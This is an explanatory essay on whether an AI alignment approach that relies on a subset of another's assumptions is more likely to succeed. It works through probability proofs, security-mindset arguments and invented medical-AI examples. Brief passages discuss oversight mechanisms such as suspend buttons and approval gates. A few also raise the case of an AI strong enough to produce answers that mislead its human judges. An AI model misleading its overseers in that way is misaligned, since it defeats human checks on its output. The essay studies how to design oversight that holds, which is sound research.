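# Does an alignment approach that needs fewer assumptions have a better chance of success?

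## What does the claim say, and who has argued this way?

The subset claim is that one approach to aligning artificial intelligence is at least as likely to succeed as another if it relies on only some of the other's assumptions and on nothing else. The claim is meant to hold whatever probabilities one gives the assumptions. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about which of the many proposed approaches will work, so a rule that could rank them without first settling that disagreement would be useful.

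Suppose a company wants a language model to answer medical questions. In approach A, human judges read every answer before a patient sees it and let through only the good ones. In approach B, the judges rate a sample of answers, the company trains the model to produce more of what they liked, and the model then answers patients on its own. A relies on the judges being able to tell good answers from bad. So does B, because inaccurate ratings would train the model to give bad answers. But B also relies on trained behaviour carrying over to new situations, in this case questions that no judge saw.

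Either assumption could be false. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that alignment can fail because human oversight fails, and that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on alignment appears, illustrates the second problem with a cat detector trained on indoor phone photos. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* says the detector probably won't work on a drone.

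An *alignment approach* is a proposed way of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. An *assumption* is a statement about the world, the AI or the people involved that an approach relies on and that may be true or false. An approach's *assumption list* contains the assumptions named in the argument that the approach will work. A's list has one entry and B's has two. A *prior* assigns a probability to each combination of true and false assumptions. Two assumptions make four combinations, and the table below gives two invented priors for them.

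| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reliable, behaviour carries over | 81% | 6% |
| Judges reliable, behaviour does not carry over | 9% | 24% |
| Judges unreliable, behaviour carries over | 5% | 10% |
| Judges unreliable, behaviour does not carry over | 5% | 60% |
| **Everything on A's list is true** | 90% | 30% |
| **Everything on B's list is true** | 81% | 6% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about almost nothing, yet both put A's list ahead of B's. The gap between the last two rows always equals the second row, the case in which the judges are reliable and the behaviour does not carry over, and a probability cannot fall below zero. (Whether a true list amounts to a successful approach is a further matter, which a proof has to deal with.)

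An order that survives this much disagreement is attractive in alignment because the probabilities are so uncertain. Intuitions vary even on whether alignment is possible in principle, as *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* notes. The figures people do offer are personal judgments. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives estimates from a presentation in early 2024, including a 5–10% chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, the estimates are 10–15% for accidentally selecting a misaligned persona and 20–25% for a separate danger, long tasks that involve influencing the world. Nobody has a track record of superhuman systems to check such estimates against. Halving one estimate and doubling another may well change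 which of the approaches that depend on them looks best.

### The advice to assume less

Much of the advice to assume little comes from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue, in November 2017. In it, a security professional explains to a philanthropist how to protect a file of passwords. The philanthropist would encrypt the file and hide the key in another part of the disk, but the designer must then still assume that an attacker cannot reach certain places. The professional would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that cannot feasibly be turned back into the original. An attacker who read the whole file would then have nothing that the system accepts as a password, so the designer would no longer need to assume that the file is unreadable.

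Yudkowsky concludes that a system's security depends on a story about why the system is safe, and that this story should rest "on as few assumptions as possible". He applies this to AI. Someone had told him that an advanced system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, while its programmers slept. He replied that no design should depend on such a guess. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer has checked it, so that it does no harm however fast it can improve. This resembles a comparison that holds under any prior, since the designer no longer needs a probability for fast improvement.

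Yudkowsky also has the professional add a caveat: "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". This caveat applies even to the password example. Hashing removes the assumption that nobody can read the file but adds the assumption that the hash is one-way, so the professional also keeps the file protected in case the hash is "secretly broken". Hiding the file and hashing alone each rely on an assumption that the other doesn't. Hashing's assumption is sounder, which is a good reason to prefer it, but not the reason in the subset claim.

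Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, summarized the advice in *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong reference page that he last edited in February 2022. He wrote that a strong argument for a system's security has as few assumptions as possible, "because each assumption is an additional chance to be wrong", that each assumption is very certain, and that the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. The first two requirements can conflict, because a longer list of assumptions is sometimes more likely to be entirely true than a shorter list of less certain ones. Ten independent assumptions that are each 95% likely have about a 60% chance of all being true, while two that are each 70% likely have a 49% chance. Demski does not say which requirement should take priority.

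His third requirement prevents anyone from shortening the list of assumptions by guaranteeing less. The newsletter Computer Things explains, for software testing, that assumptions also weaken a guarantee. "The system has this property" is a stronger statement than "the system has this property whenever our assumptions hold", and every assumption added to the second statement weakens it further.

A LessWrong user called fvncc came nearer to a systematic comparison in 2023, in a comment under *Speedrunning 4 mistakes*, a post by a programmer named Quinn on why formal proofs will not solve alignment. Fvncc proposed a table with alignment approaches as rows and the assumptions they need as columns. Researchers would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions were in aggregate, and would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-grounded ones. Fvncc's example of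 a broad assumption was that pure self-supervised learning (training a model to predict parts of its data from other parts) does not produce strategic behaviour. Fvncc thought this almost certainly unjustifiable in the real world, but a good starting point for reasoning about other schemes. Someone replying in the thread criticised the word "implicitly" in the proposal, arguing that most of the work in a field this young happens implicitly, and that formal methods "do not second guess assumptions" once someone has written them down as premises. An informal table has the same limitation, because it includes only the assumptions somebody has thought of.

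The most recent example, *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, raises a worry about one research programme, computational superimitation (COSI), which attempts to specify mathematically what an aligned machine should aim at. According to the essay, COSI seems to rest on "a totally different set of assumptions" from other such attempts, and very few people understand those assumptions well enough to question them. The essay also expresses the hope that Vanessa Kosoy and a colleague will not decide by themselves that they have specified alignment properly and then build a superintelligence based on it. Kosoy is research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In a funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy wrote that CORAL's aim includes proving that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

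Kosoy answered on behalf of CORAL that the group does hope to build a superintelligence on COSI or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have passed extensive checks. The theoretical checks begin with reducing the assumptions as far as possible to a simple and intuitive core. Kosoy would then study their implications in detail and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. For the practical checks, the group would build scaled-down models and study them with interpretability tools (methods for finding out what goes on inside a model) derived from the same theory. Even then, the group would go ahead only if it could no longer wait for stronger validation because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree on a pause. Reducing the assumptions is thus one part of a longer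 programme, and most of the rest aims to make the remaining assumptions more credible.

### Counting, weighting and containment

This advice mixes three different comparisons, which a third approach helps to separate. In approach C, researchers read a model's plans from its internal activity and block the bad ones, without a human judge rating any answers. A small version of fvncc's table looks like this.

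| Approach | Judges can tell good answers from bad | Trained behaviour carries over | Researchers can read the model's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | needed | | |
| B | needed | needed | |
| C | | | needed |

Counting gives A and C one assumption each and B two, so B comes last. But the count depends on wording. Near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, the professional splits the assumption "Nobody can guess the password" into two: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability, here equivalent to about a quadrillion equally likely passwords), and no attacker can make more than a trillion tries. The professional then splits the second into three: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. This turns one assumption into four without changing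 how safe the system is. The split is still useful because a limit on connections is much easier to investigate than "nobody can guess".

The count can just as easily go down, because all of an alignment approach's assumptions could be replaced with the single assumption that the approach works. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell note in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that one can always assume a construction is secure. That is a single, precise assumption, and it makes the proof of security trivial. Cryptographers don't accept it, partly because they prefer assumptions that people have tested for years to one introduced just for a particular proof.

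Weighting means judging how plausible the assumptions are together. fvncc's ranking would do this, and Yudkowsky's caveat about true and false assumptions belongs here too. Weighting can compare any two approaches, but it needs numbers, or at least judgments that stand in for numbers. If the optimist and the pessimist from the first table both give C's assumption a 50% chance, the optimist prefers B to C, by 81% to 50%, and the pessimist prefers C to B, by 50% to 6%. To agree on a ranking, they would first have to settle their disagreement about judges and trained behaviour, which the exercise was meant to make unnecessary.

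Comparing by containment means checking only whether everything on one list is also on the other. A's list lies inside B's, so A comes ahead of B. Of the three comparisons, only this one gives an order that holds under any prior, but it often gives no order at all. It cannot rank C against A or B, because C's list neither contains nor lies inside either of theirs. If COSI's assumptions really are totally different from those of its rivals, containment cannot rank it against them either, however far Kosoy manages to reduce its assumptions.

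Someone who shows that A makes fewer assumptions than B may have shown that A needs some of B's assumptions and no others, or only that A's list is shorter. The two are easy to confuse because the first implies the second.

### The nearest published statements

There seems to be no standard statement of the subset claim in writing on alignment. The wording at the start is reconstructed from arguments by Yudkowsky, Demski, fvncc and Kosoy, none of whom states it in that form. The two closest published versions come from neighbouring fields, and both are stated with conditions.

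Katz and Lindell consider two equally efficient encryption schemes that provably meet the same definition of security under different assumptions. If the second scheme's assumption implies the first's, they advise choosing the first scheme, since its assumption may be true even if the second's is false. If neither assumption implies the other, the general rule is to prefer the one that researchers have studied more, or the simpler one. Comparing assumptions by implication covers cases where one list contains another, since a longer list implies any part of itself. It also works when assumptions are reworded, because a change such as splitting the password assumption into four hardly affects what the list implies.

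The other version concerns computers that must keep working when some of their parts fail. In his 2004 conference slides, *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, David Powell defines an assumption's "coverage" as the probability that it holds in the real system. The notion comes from a paper he published in 1992. If assumption X implies assumption Y, then Y's coverage is at least as high as X's. Powell warns in his conclusions that models with more permissive assumptions have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

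Powell's main example compares two designs that must survive one fault. One assumes that a faulty unit simply stops, and it needs two units. The more cautious design allows a faulty unit to do anything, including send false messages, and it needs four. Powell supposes that a unit lasts five years on average and that a mission takes ten hours. If faulty units always stop, the two-unit system fails about once in 19 million missions and the four-unit system about once in 3 million, because with four units there are more chances for two to break. The cautious design is more reliable only if fewer than roughly 99.94% of faults are simple stops. Both designs also assume, in the same words, that at most one unit fails. That condition is harder for four units to meet than for two, so the cautious design's assumptions are not a subset of the other's, though they look like one.

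## Under what conditions does the claim follow?

Powell's cautious design shows how easily one set of assumptions can be mistaken for a subset of another. A proof helps to catch such mistakes, because it has to include every condition that the subset claim needs.

The proof treats an assumption as a set of possible situations. A situation is a description of the world, the AI and the people involved that is complete enough to determine whether each approach works. For example, the assumption that judges can tell good answers from bad is the set of all situations in which they can. Philosophers often treat statements this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), for instance, identifies a proposition with the possible worlds in which it is true. Several assumptions together correspond to the situations that all their sets share, so adding another assumption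 can shrink this shared set but never enlarge it.

An approach's *success set* is the set of situations in which it works. A list of assumptions is *sufficient* if the approach works whenever all of them are true, and *necessary* if the approach fails whenever any of them is false. A list can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. For example, Approach B, in which the trained model answers patients on its own, can't work unless patients can read the answers. A list containing only the assumption that they can is therefore necessary for B, but far from sufficient.

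### The proof

Approach A works in every situation in which approach B works if three conditions hold. Every assumption on A's list must also be on B's, B must work only if all the assumptions on its list are true, and A must work whenever all the assumptions on its own list are true.

1. B's list is necessary, so everything on B's list is true in this situation.
2. B's list includes A's, so everything on A's list is true in it too.
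3. A's list is sufficient, so A works in it.

A therefore works in every situation in which B works. In symbols, let S(A) and S(B) be the success sets, and let T(A) and T(B) be the sets of situations in which everything on A's list or on B's list is true. With ⊆ for "lies inside", the three steps are

S(B) ⊆ T(B) ⊆ T(A) ⊆ S(A).

The rest is a fact about probability. A's success set consists of B's success set plus any situations in which A works and B fails. Probabilities of sets that don't overlap add up, so under any prior P

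P(S(A)) = P(S(B)) + P(A works and B fails).

The last term cannot be negative, so A is at least as likely to succeed as B.

The claim follows if A works whenever everything on its list is true and B fails whenever anything on A's list is false. B's list need not be sufficient, because further ways for B to fail only help A. A's list need not be necessary, because sometimes working when its assumptions are false doesn't lower A's chance of success. The proof doesn't need B's extra assumption either. In the medical example, the two conditions are that A works if the judges are reliable and that B fails if they are not. Whether trained behaviour carries over to new questions, which seemed to be the whole case against B, affects only how much more likely A is than B to succeed.

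The conditions that the proof does require are harder to establish. People who propose an approach usually list its assumptions when arguing that it will work, and a good argument of that kind shows that the list is sufficient. The proof needs a sufficient list for A. For B, somebody has to show that the approach cannot work without the assumptions on A's list, and B's supporters have little reason to try. If we know only that both lists are sufficient, then the premises of the argument for A are at least as likely to all be true as the premises of the argument for B. B might still be more likely to work, because it might succeed in situations that the argument for it does not cover.

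### The example in numbers

The table below gives a third invented prior, between the optimist's and the pessimist's, and adds a new approach, D. In D, the company trains the model on old cases where the right answer is already known from medical records, and the model then answers patients on its own. D relies on trained behaviour carrying over but not on the judges, since they don't have to rate anything. For the table, we assume that each approach works if and only if everything on its list is true.

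| Situation | Probability | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges reliable, behaviour carries over | 40% | works | works | works |
| Judges reliable, behaviour does not carry over | 20% | works | fails | fails |
| Judges unreliable, behaviour carries over | 30% | fails | fails | works |
| Judges unreliable, behaviour does not carry over | 10% | fails | fails | fails |
| **Chance of success** | | **60%** | **40%** | **70%** |

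A again leads B by the probability of the second row, here 20 percentage points, and no row has B working and A failing.

The two assumptions are not independent here. The judges have a 60% chance of being reliable, and behaviour has a 70% chance of carrying over, so if the assumptions were independent, both would be true with a probability of 42%, not 40%. The proof doesn't require independence, because it never multiplies probabilities. Somebody who knew only the 60% and the 70%, and not how the assumptions are related, could still put limits on B's chances with a formula from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The chance that both are true is at least 60% + 70% − 100% = 30%, and at most the smaller of the two figures, 60%. B's chances can therefore equal A's, if behaviour always carries over when the judges are reliable, but cannot exceed them.

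Whether A or D is more likely to succeed depends on the prior, because each works in some situations where the other fails. The first row counts equally for both and the last row for neither, so only the two middle rows affect the comparison. *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013) lists this cancelling of the common part among the properties of likelihood orderings. Under the prior in the table, the situations in which only A works have a probability of 20% and those in which only D works have 30%, so D is more likely to succeed. The optimist and the pessimist would both favor A, the optimist giving A 90% and D 86%, and the pessimist 30% and 16%.

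### The conjunction rule

The middle step of the proof, from B's list to A's, applies the *conjunction rule*: two statements together cannot be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. They note that it holds whether or not the statements are independent, and however probabilities are assigned to the same set of possibilities. It also holds in several theories of uncertainty that don't use ordinary probabilities.

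People still break the rule. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events together, although every future that contains both events contains the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that discusses this experiment, concludes that extra assumptions can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable.

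The same could happen with alignment proposals. People may well find a plan in which careful ratings lead to good training, and good training to good behaviour in the clinic, more convincing than a plan in which somebody simply reads the answers. Checking whether one plan's list of assumptions contains the other's is a reasonable protection against being persuaded by detail.

The point can also be put as a bet. Tversky and Kahneman asked 59 people to imagine betting on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (63%) preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence cannot come up without the shorter one. In a similar problem, with the extra green at the start, they showed 88 other people two arguments and asked which was correct. 76% chose the argument that a bettor can win on the shorter sequence and lose on the longer,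 but never the other way round. The proof above has the same form, with success sets in place of winning rolls.

However, the conjunction rule covers only the middle step, which compares the probability that everything on one list is true with the probability that everything on the other is. The steps before and after it connect the lists to success. These are claims about how the approaches work, and no rule of probability can establish them.

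### The converse

Conversely, if A is at least as likely as B to succeed under every prior, then A's success set must contain B's.

To see why, suppose there were a situation in which B works and A fails. Under a prior that gives this situation a probability of 100%, B is certain to succeed and A is certain to fail, which contradicts the starting assumption. The argument also works with a less extreme prior. If the prior gives this situation 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over all the others, B is at least 99% likely to work and A is at most 1% likely to work.

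A is at least as likely to succeed as B under every prior if and only if A works in every situation where B works. The subset claim is about the sets of situations in which each approach succeeds. Comparing the lists of assumptions can show that one of these sets contains the other, but it can miss cases where this is true.

Even if A is at least as likely as B to succeed under any prior, its lead may be zero. A prior that puts all its probability on a situation in which both approaches work, or on one in which both fail, makes them equally likely to succeed. For A to be strictly more likely to succeed under every prior, it would have to work in every situation and B in none. In an ordinary case, the most one can say is that A is strictly more likely to succeed under every prior that gives some probability to "A works and B fails".

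A longer list does not guarantee even that. One assumption in Yudkowsky's dialogue was that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries at a password. Adding the assumption that no attacker can make more than two trillion would lengthen the list, but the list would be true in exactly the same situations. The lead also disappears for anyone who is certain that trained behaviour carries over whenever the judges are reliable, because they give the second row of the table a probability of zero.

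### Passwords: containment without nested lists

The security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI both hashes the passwords and protects the file that holds them. If we compare this design with a protected file of unhashed passwords only by listing each one's assumptions, we can miss that the hashed design keeps the passwords safe whenever the unhashed one does.

Take success to mean that no attacker gets a working password out of the file. Plain storage succeeds only if the file stays unread. Hashed storage succeeds then too, provided that the file has the same protection. It also succeeds when an attacker reads the file, as long as the hash is one-way and the passwords are hard to guess. (If somebody has chosen "password", the attacker can hash that word and look for a match.)

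| Situation | Plain storage | Hashed storage |
|---|---|---|
| File unread, hash one-way and passwords hard to guess | safe | safe |
| File unread, hash broken or passwords easy to guess | safe | safe |
| File read, hash one-way and passwords hard to guess | unsafe | safe |
| File read, hash broken or passwords easy to guess | unsafe | unsafe |

Hashed storage is safe in every row where plain storage is safe, and in one more. It is therefore at least as likely to be safe under any prior, even for someone who suspects the hash is broken. Comparing the assumptions behind each design doesn't reveal this. The argument for plain storage assumes only that the file stays unread, while the usual argument for hashing makes two different assumptions, that the hash is one-way and that passwords are hard to guess. Hashing is the better design even though the usual argument for it makes more assumptions.

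Either of two lists of assumptions is enough for hashed storage to be secure, so neither list is necessary. They can be combined into a single assumption that either the file stays unread, or the hash is one-way and the passwords are hard to guess. The assumption behind plain storage implies this one, so Katz and Lindell's rule of comparing assumptions by what they imply applies here.

The professional also mentions an attacker who reads a password from the computer's memory just after the user has typed it. This attack defeats both designs, so it removes the same situations from both success sets and doesn't change their order. A weakness that only hashed storage has could change the order.

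Yudkowsky gives a similar pair of designs for AI. In one, the system uses new capabilities as it discovers them, while an operator watches and presses a suspend button if necessary. In the other, the system waits for the operator's approval before it uses a new capability. The suspend button helps only if the operator is at the desk and reacts quickly enough, while the waiting design does not depend on either. It has a better chance of success under any prior if the waiting mechanism works wherever the button would have, and if the operator would not approve anything they would have stopped in time while watching.

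### One prior for both approaches

The philanthropist in the dialogue wants to hide one encryption key, and the professional asks why one shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. If containment is the only concern, each new key does no harm, because the passwords stay safe as long as the attacker misses at least one key.

The professional's first objection is that the chances of finding the keys are not independent. An attacker who has found the file and the first key can probably read the disk directly, and will find the other keys the same way. The order stays the same, but the gain from extra keys is tiny.

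The other, more serious objection is that each hiding place needs special code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the attacker read the disk. In that case, the file is less likely to stay unread with the seven-key design than with the simple one. The comparison assumed that the choice of design doesn't affect the probabilities of the situations, but here it does.

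Decision theorists illustrate this mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the student reasons that studying is wasted effort for someone who will pass and for someone who will fail, and so concludes that it is better not to study. This overlooks that studying raises the chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version. Not studying is better by 4 points of value if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. But the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without it, so the average value is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, explicitly states the needed condition, *act-state independence*, which requires that the actual situation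 not depend on the decision.

The medical example could violate this condition. Approach A may require judges to read thousands of answers a day, while approach B lets them take their time rating a sample. Suppose the judges have a 60% chance of being reliable when they rate a sample but only a 35% chance when they read every answer. A's chance of success is then 35%, and B's is still 40%. The lists look nested because both contain the words "judges can tell good answers from bad".

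One can repair the description by putting the dependence into the situations, as the philosopher David Lewis did for decision theory in general. His situations specify how the things a person cares about depend on what that person does. In one kind of situation, the judges *would* be reliable on a sample but *would not* be reliable on the full load. Choosing an approach does not change which of these statements are true, so a single prior can again serve for both approaches. But A's list now contains "reliable on the full load" and B's contains "reliable on a sample". If B works in some situation in which the judges could not have coped with the full load, A's success set no longer contains B's. The comparison still fails after the repair, but the fault is now in the lists, where it is easier to see than in the prior.

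The choice of an approach can also be evidence of something it doesn't cause. If companies adopt A mainly for models they already distrust, A will fail more often in practice than B, even though adopting A made no model worse. Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such evidence should count in a decision. The subset claim needs only a prior that the person comparing the approaches fixes before learning who chose which one. Success rates from actual projects can't substitute for that prior unless the projects were equally difficult.

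A simpler way to end up with two priors is to have each team assess only its own approach. If A's team shares the pessimist's views and B's team shares the optimist's, they will report a 30% chance for A and an 81% chance for B. But if each team assessed both approaches, both teams would give A the higher chance.

### When not every prior counts

The subset claim ranks one approach at least as high as another if the first is at least as likely to succeed under every admissible prior. Economists, logicians and philosophers have studied this unanimity rule as part of *imprecise probability*, which uses a set of priors to represent a person's uncertainty when a single prior would be too exact. The set is often pictured as a committee whose members each hold one prior and which reports only what they all accept. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) works out which orderings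 of events such a set can produce, and *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022) uses the same definition of "more likely".

In these terms, the proof and its converse describe the largest possible committee, which has a member for every prior. Troffaes uses this committee to model complete ignorance. It accepts that one approach is at least as likely to succeed as another exactly when the first approach's success set contains the second's.

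Smaller committees agree on more comparisons. A committee of the optimist and the pessimist ranks A above D, because the optimist gives them 90% and 86% and the pessimist gives them 30% and 16%. If the committee also includes the holder of the prior in this section's table, who gives A 60% and D 70%, its members no longer agree. Alon and Lehrer prove the general relation for two orderings of this kind. The ordering that leaves more comparisons open has the larger set of priors behind it, provided each set includes every prior compatible with its ordering.

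An example from Troffaes shows that one option can be better under every prior in a small set even when the options are not nested. A coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Neither bet is better in both cases, but the second is worth more on average only if the chance of heads is above 75%, so the first is better under every admissible prior. Only a prior-by-prior comparison shows this. The first bet is worth between 1.12 and 2.8 on average and the second between about 0.93 and 2.78, so the bets look almost the same if one compares only these ranges.

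Researchers could therefore rank A against D by ruling out some priors. For instance, they might agree that "only the judges' part works" is more likely than "only the training part works". This is sensible if they have evidence for it, but it is weighting, and anyone who rejects the evidence can reject the ranking.

Until they agree on something like this, A and D are unranked, not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two options are equally good, any small improvement to one makes it the better option. But a small improvement to A, such as a second judge for the most difficult answers, leaves A and D unranked as long as there is still a situation in which only D works.

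### Which step each condition supports

People usually state the subset claim with only one condition, that one list of assumptions contains the other. The proof needs four more, each for a different step.

| Unstated condition | Step that fails without it | How it could be false in the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| B fails whenever something on A's list is false | If B works, the shared assumptions are true | The model learned sound medicine before the judges rated anything, and bad ratings do not spoil it |
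| A shared assumption means the same on both lists | If B's list is true, A's list is true | A needs the judges to be right about every answer, and B only about most |
| A's list leaves nothing out | If A's list is true, A works | There are too few judges to read every answer in time |
| Both approaches face the same prior | The larger success set is at least as probable | The workload in A makes the judges less reliable |

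Any one of these can reverse the order. Under this section's prior, B would overtake A, 70% to 60%, if it also worked whenever the judges were unreliable but trained behaviour carried over. If there were enough judges only half the time, whatever else was true, A would drop to 30% and B would stay at 40%.

The proof compares only the probabilities of success and failure, so it doesn't account for how much harm an approach does when it fails. Under Troffaes's more general rule, which allows outcomes of any value, A would rank ahead of B regardless of anyone's beliefs only if A's outcome were at least as good as B's in *every* situation, including those in which both fail. In the table above, A and B both fail when the judges are unreliable, and the proof treats these failures as equal even if one approach leaves patients without an answer and the other gives them a dangerous one.

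## Can an extra assumption make success more likely?

The subset claim treats an approach as a chain, which holds only if every link holds, so removing a link cannot make it weaker. But many systems don't work this way. Some become more reliable when a part is added, and a few fail because one of their parts works.

### Chains and other systems

Reliability engineers give each part of a system the value 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A *structure function* maps each combination of these values to whether the whole system works. For an alignment approach, the parts are assumptions, and each one "works" if it is true.

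Engineers call a chain a *series system*. Its structure function multiplies the values of the parts,

φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ,

so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose somebody builds a second chain from only some of these parts. The product for the long chain is the product for the short one multiplied by some more zeros and ones, so it can never be larger. The short chain works whenever the long one does, and it is at least as reliable however the failures are related. If 20 independent parts each have a 99% chance of working, a chain of all 20 has about an 82% chance and a chain of ten has about a 90% chance.

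In other systems, an extra part can make success more likely. Suppose three judges vote on each medical answer, and each is independently right 90% of the time. The majority is right 97.2% of the time. If one judge leaves and the remaining two both have to be right, the chance of a correct answer falls to 81%. The larger panel relies on more people, but it can still be right when one of them is wrong. A *parallel system* works if at least one part works. Two independent parts that each have a 90% chance of working give it a 99% chance, and removing one lowers that to 90%.

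In chains, majority votes and parallel systems, repairing a part never breaks the system. Such a system is *monotone*. Similarly, an approach is monotone if one more true assumption never turns its success into failure. Engineers also use a stricter term, *coherent*. As Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews explain in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams*, a coherent system is monotone and each of its parts affects whether the system works in at least one combination of working and failed states of the other parts.

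Monotonicity reduces the number of cases that need checking. Suppose approach A, in which judges read every answer, works when the judges are reliable and every other assumption under discussion is false. If A is monotone, it must also work when any of the others are true, so this one case shows that reliable judges are enough. Otherwise, with ten other assumptions, there are 1,024 combinations of true and false, and A could fail in any that nobody has examined.

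Monotonicity alone does not make the subset claim true, though. The panel of three judges is monotone, but it gets worse when it loses a judge. For the claim to hold, B must also fail whenever an assumption it shares with A is false, as a chain would.

### When B works without reliable judges

With the probabilities from the earlier table, approach A has a 60% chance of success. Approach B (train on the judges' ratings, then let the model answer alone) has a 40% chance if it needs both reliable judges and behaviour that carries over. If B also works when behaviour carries over but the judges are unreliable, its chance rises to 70%, which is higher than A's.

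This could happen if the model had already learned sound medicine from textbooks. If the judges' mistakes are scattered, the bad ratings may largely cancel out and leave the model answering about as well as before. An approach's *fallback behaviour* is what it does when one of its assumptions is false. The usual argument for B is about how good ratings improve a model, so it doesn't cover this fallback.

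With a complete fallback, B works in exactly the same situations as approach D, which trains the model on medical records and needs no judges. The judges are then an idle part, so B is still monotone but no longer coherent.

A partial fallback is more plausible. It would give B its 40% plus some share of the 30% of cases in which only the behaviour carries over, and it would have to work in more than two thirds of those cases for B to overtake A. Even with a complete fallback, the optimist and the pessimist would give B a lower chance than A, because both rate D below A. The fallback therefore disproves the claim that A does better "under any prior", but it doesn't show that B is usually better.

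A may have a fallback too. If unreliable judges let through whatever the model writes, and the model writes sound answers, patients get sound answers. A would then also work in those 30% of cases, bringing its total to 90% and restoring its original lead of 20 percentage points over B. B can overtake A only if unreliable judges do more damage by blocking answers than by rating them. This could happen if judges with outdated views blocked every answer based on recent research, but rated too few answers to undo what the model had learned from thousands of papers. Anyone comparing A and B would have to find out which kind of mistake their judges make.

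### When a true assumption does harm

Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews use a road junction as an example of a system that is not monotone. Two cars approach a red light, one behind the other, while a third car has the right of way to cross in front of them. There is a collision if the front car runs the light and hits the third car, or if the front car stops and the car behind drives into it.

Now suppose the driver behind isn't braking and the crossing car has stalled before the junction. If the front car stops, as it should, the car behind hits it, but if the front car runs the light, there is no accident. Or suppose the front car is running the light and the crossing car has stalled out of its way. Getting the crossing car going again then causes an accident. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews note that, in general, repairing a failed part can make such a system fail, and the failure of one more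 part can make a failed system work.

Something similar can happen to an alignment approach when AI becomes more capable. In a new approach, E, judges read every answer, as in A, but AI assistants first search each answer for mistakes and explain them to the judges. E assumes that the judges are medically competent and that the AI assistants are strong enough to find mistakes that doctors overlook. A seems to need only the first assumption, so E's list of assumptions contains A's.

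However, AI also writes the answers, and a model that can find mistakes doctors overlook may well make such mistakes itself, because its answers use more research and longer arguments than a doctor can check alone. Suppose that unaided judges cannot evaluate such answers. The table below uses the probabilities from the earlier example but replaces "behaviour carries over" with "AI is strong" and "judges reliable" with "judges competent".

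| Situation | Probability | A: judges alone | E: judges with AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges competent, AI strong | 40% | fails | works |
| Judges competent, AI weak | 20% | works | fails |
| Judges not competent, AI strong | 30% | fails | fails |
| Judges not competent, AI weak | 10% | fails | fails |
| **Chance of success** | | **20%** | **40%** |

The approach with fewer assumptions is half as likely to succeed as the other, and the two never work in the same situation. If strong AI became more likely and nothing else changed, E's chance of success would rise and A's would fall.

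One way to look for such cases is to take each assumption that is only on the longer list, suppose it is true, and ask whether the approach with the shorter list would still work. Another clue is a "not" in an approach's conditions. In fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of events cause a system to fail, a tree that combines events only with "and" and "or" is coherent, while one that also uses "not" may be non-coherent, according to Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews. A full statement of A's conditions has to say that AI is *not* strong enough to mislead the judges, and rewording this as "AI is weak" would hide the "not" without changing the condition.

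The junction example also suggests a way to drop an assumption. Both descriptions of a collision mention what the front car does, but Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews derive a third that doesn't. If the car behind fails to stop and the crossing car drives on, there is a collision whatever the front car does. The same logic applies to success. A works if the judges are competent and AI is weak, and E works if the judges are competent and AI is strong. A company that switched from A to E at the right time would therefore need only competent judges, and would have a 60% chance of success. But it would have to notice when to switch. AI would also have to be strong enough to help doctors by the time it was strong enough to mislead them, and the table doesn't guarantee this.

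### When the choice of approach changes the odds

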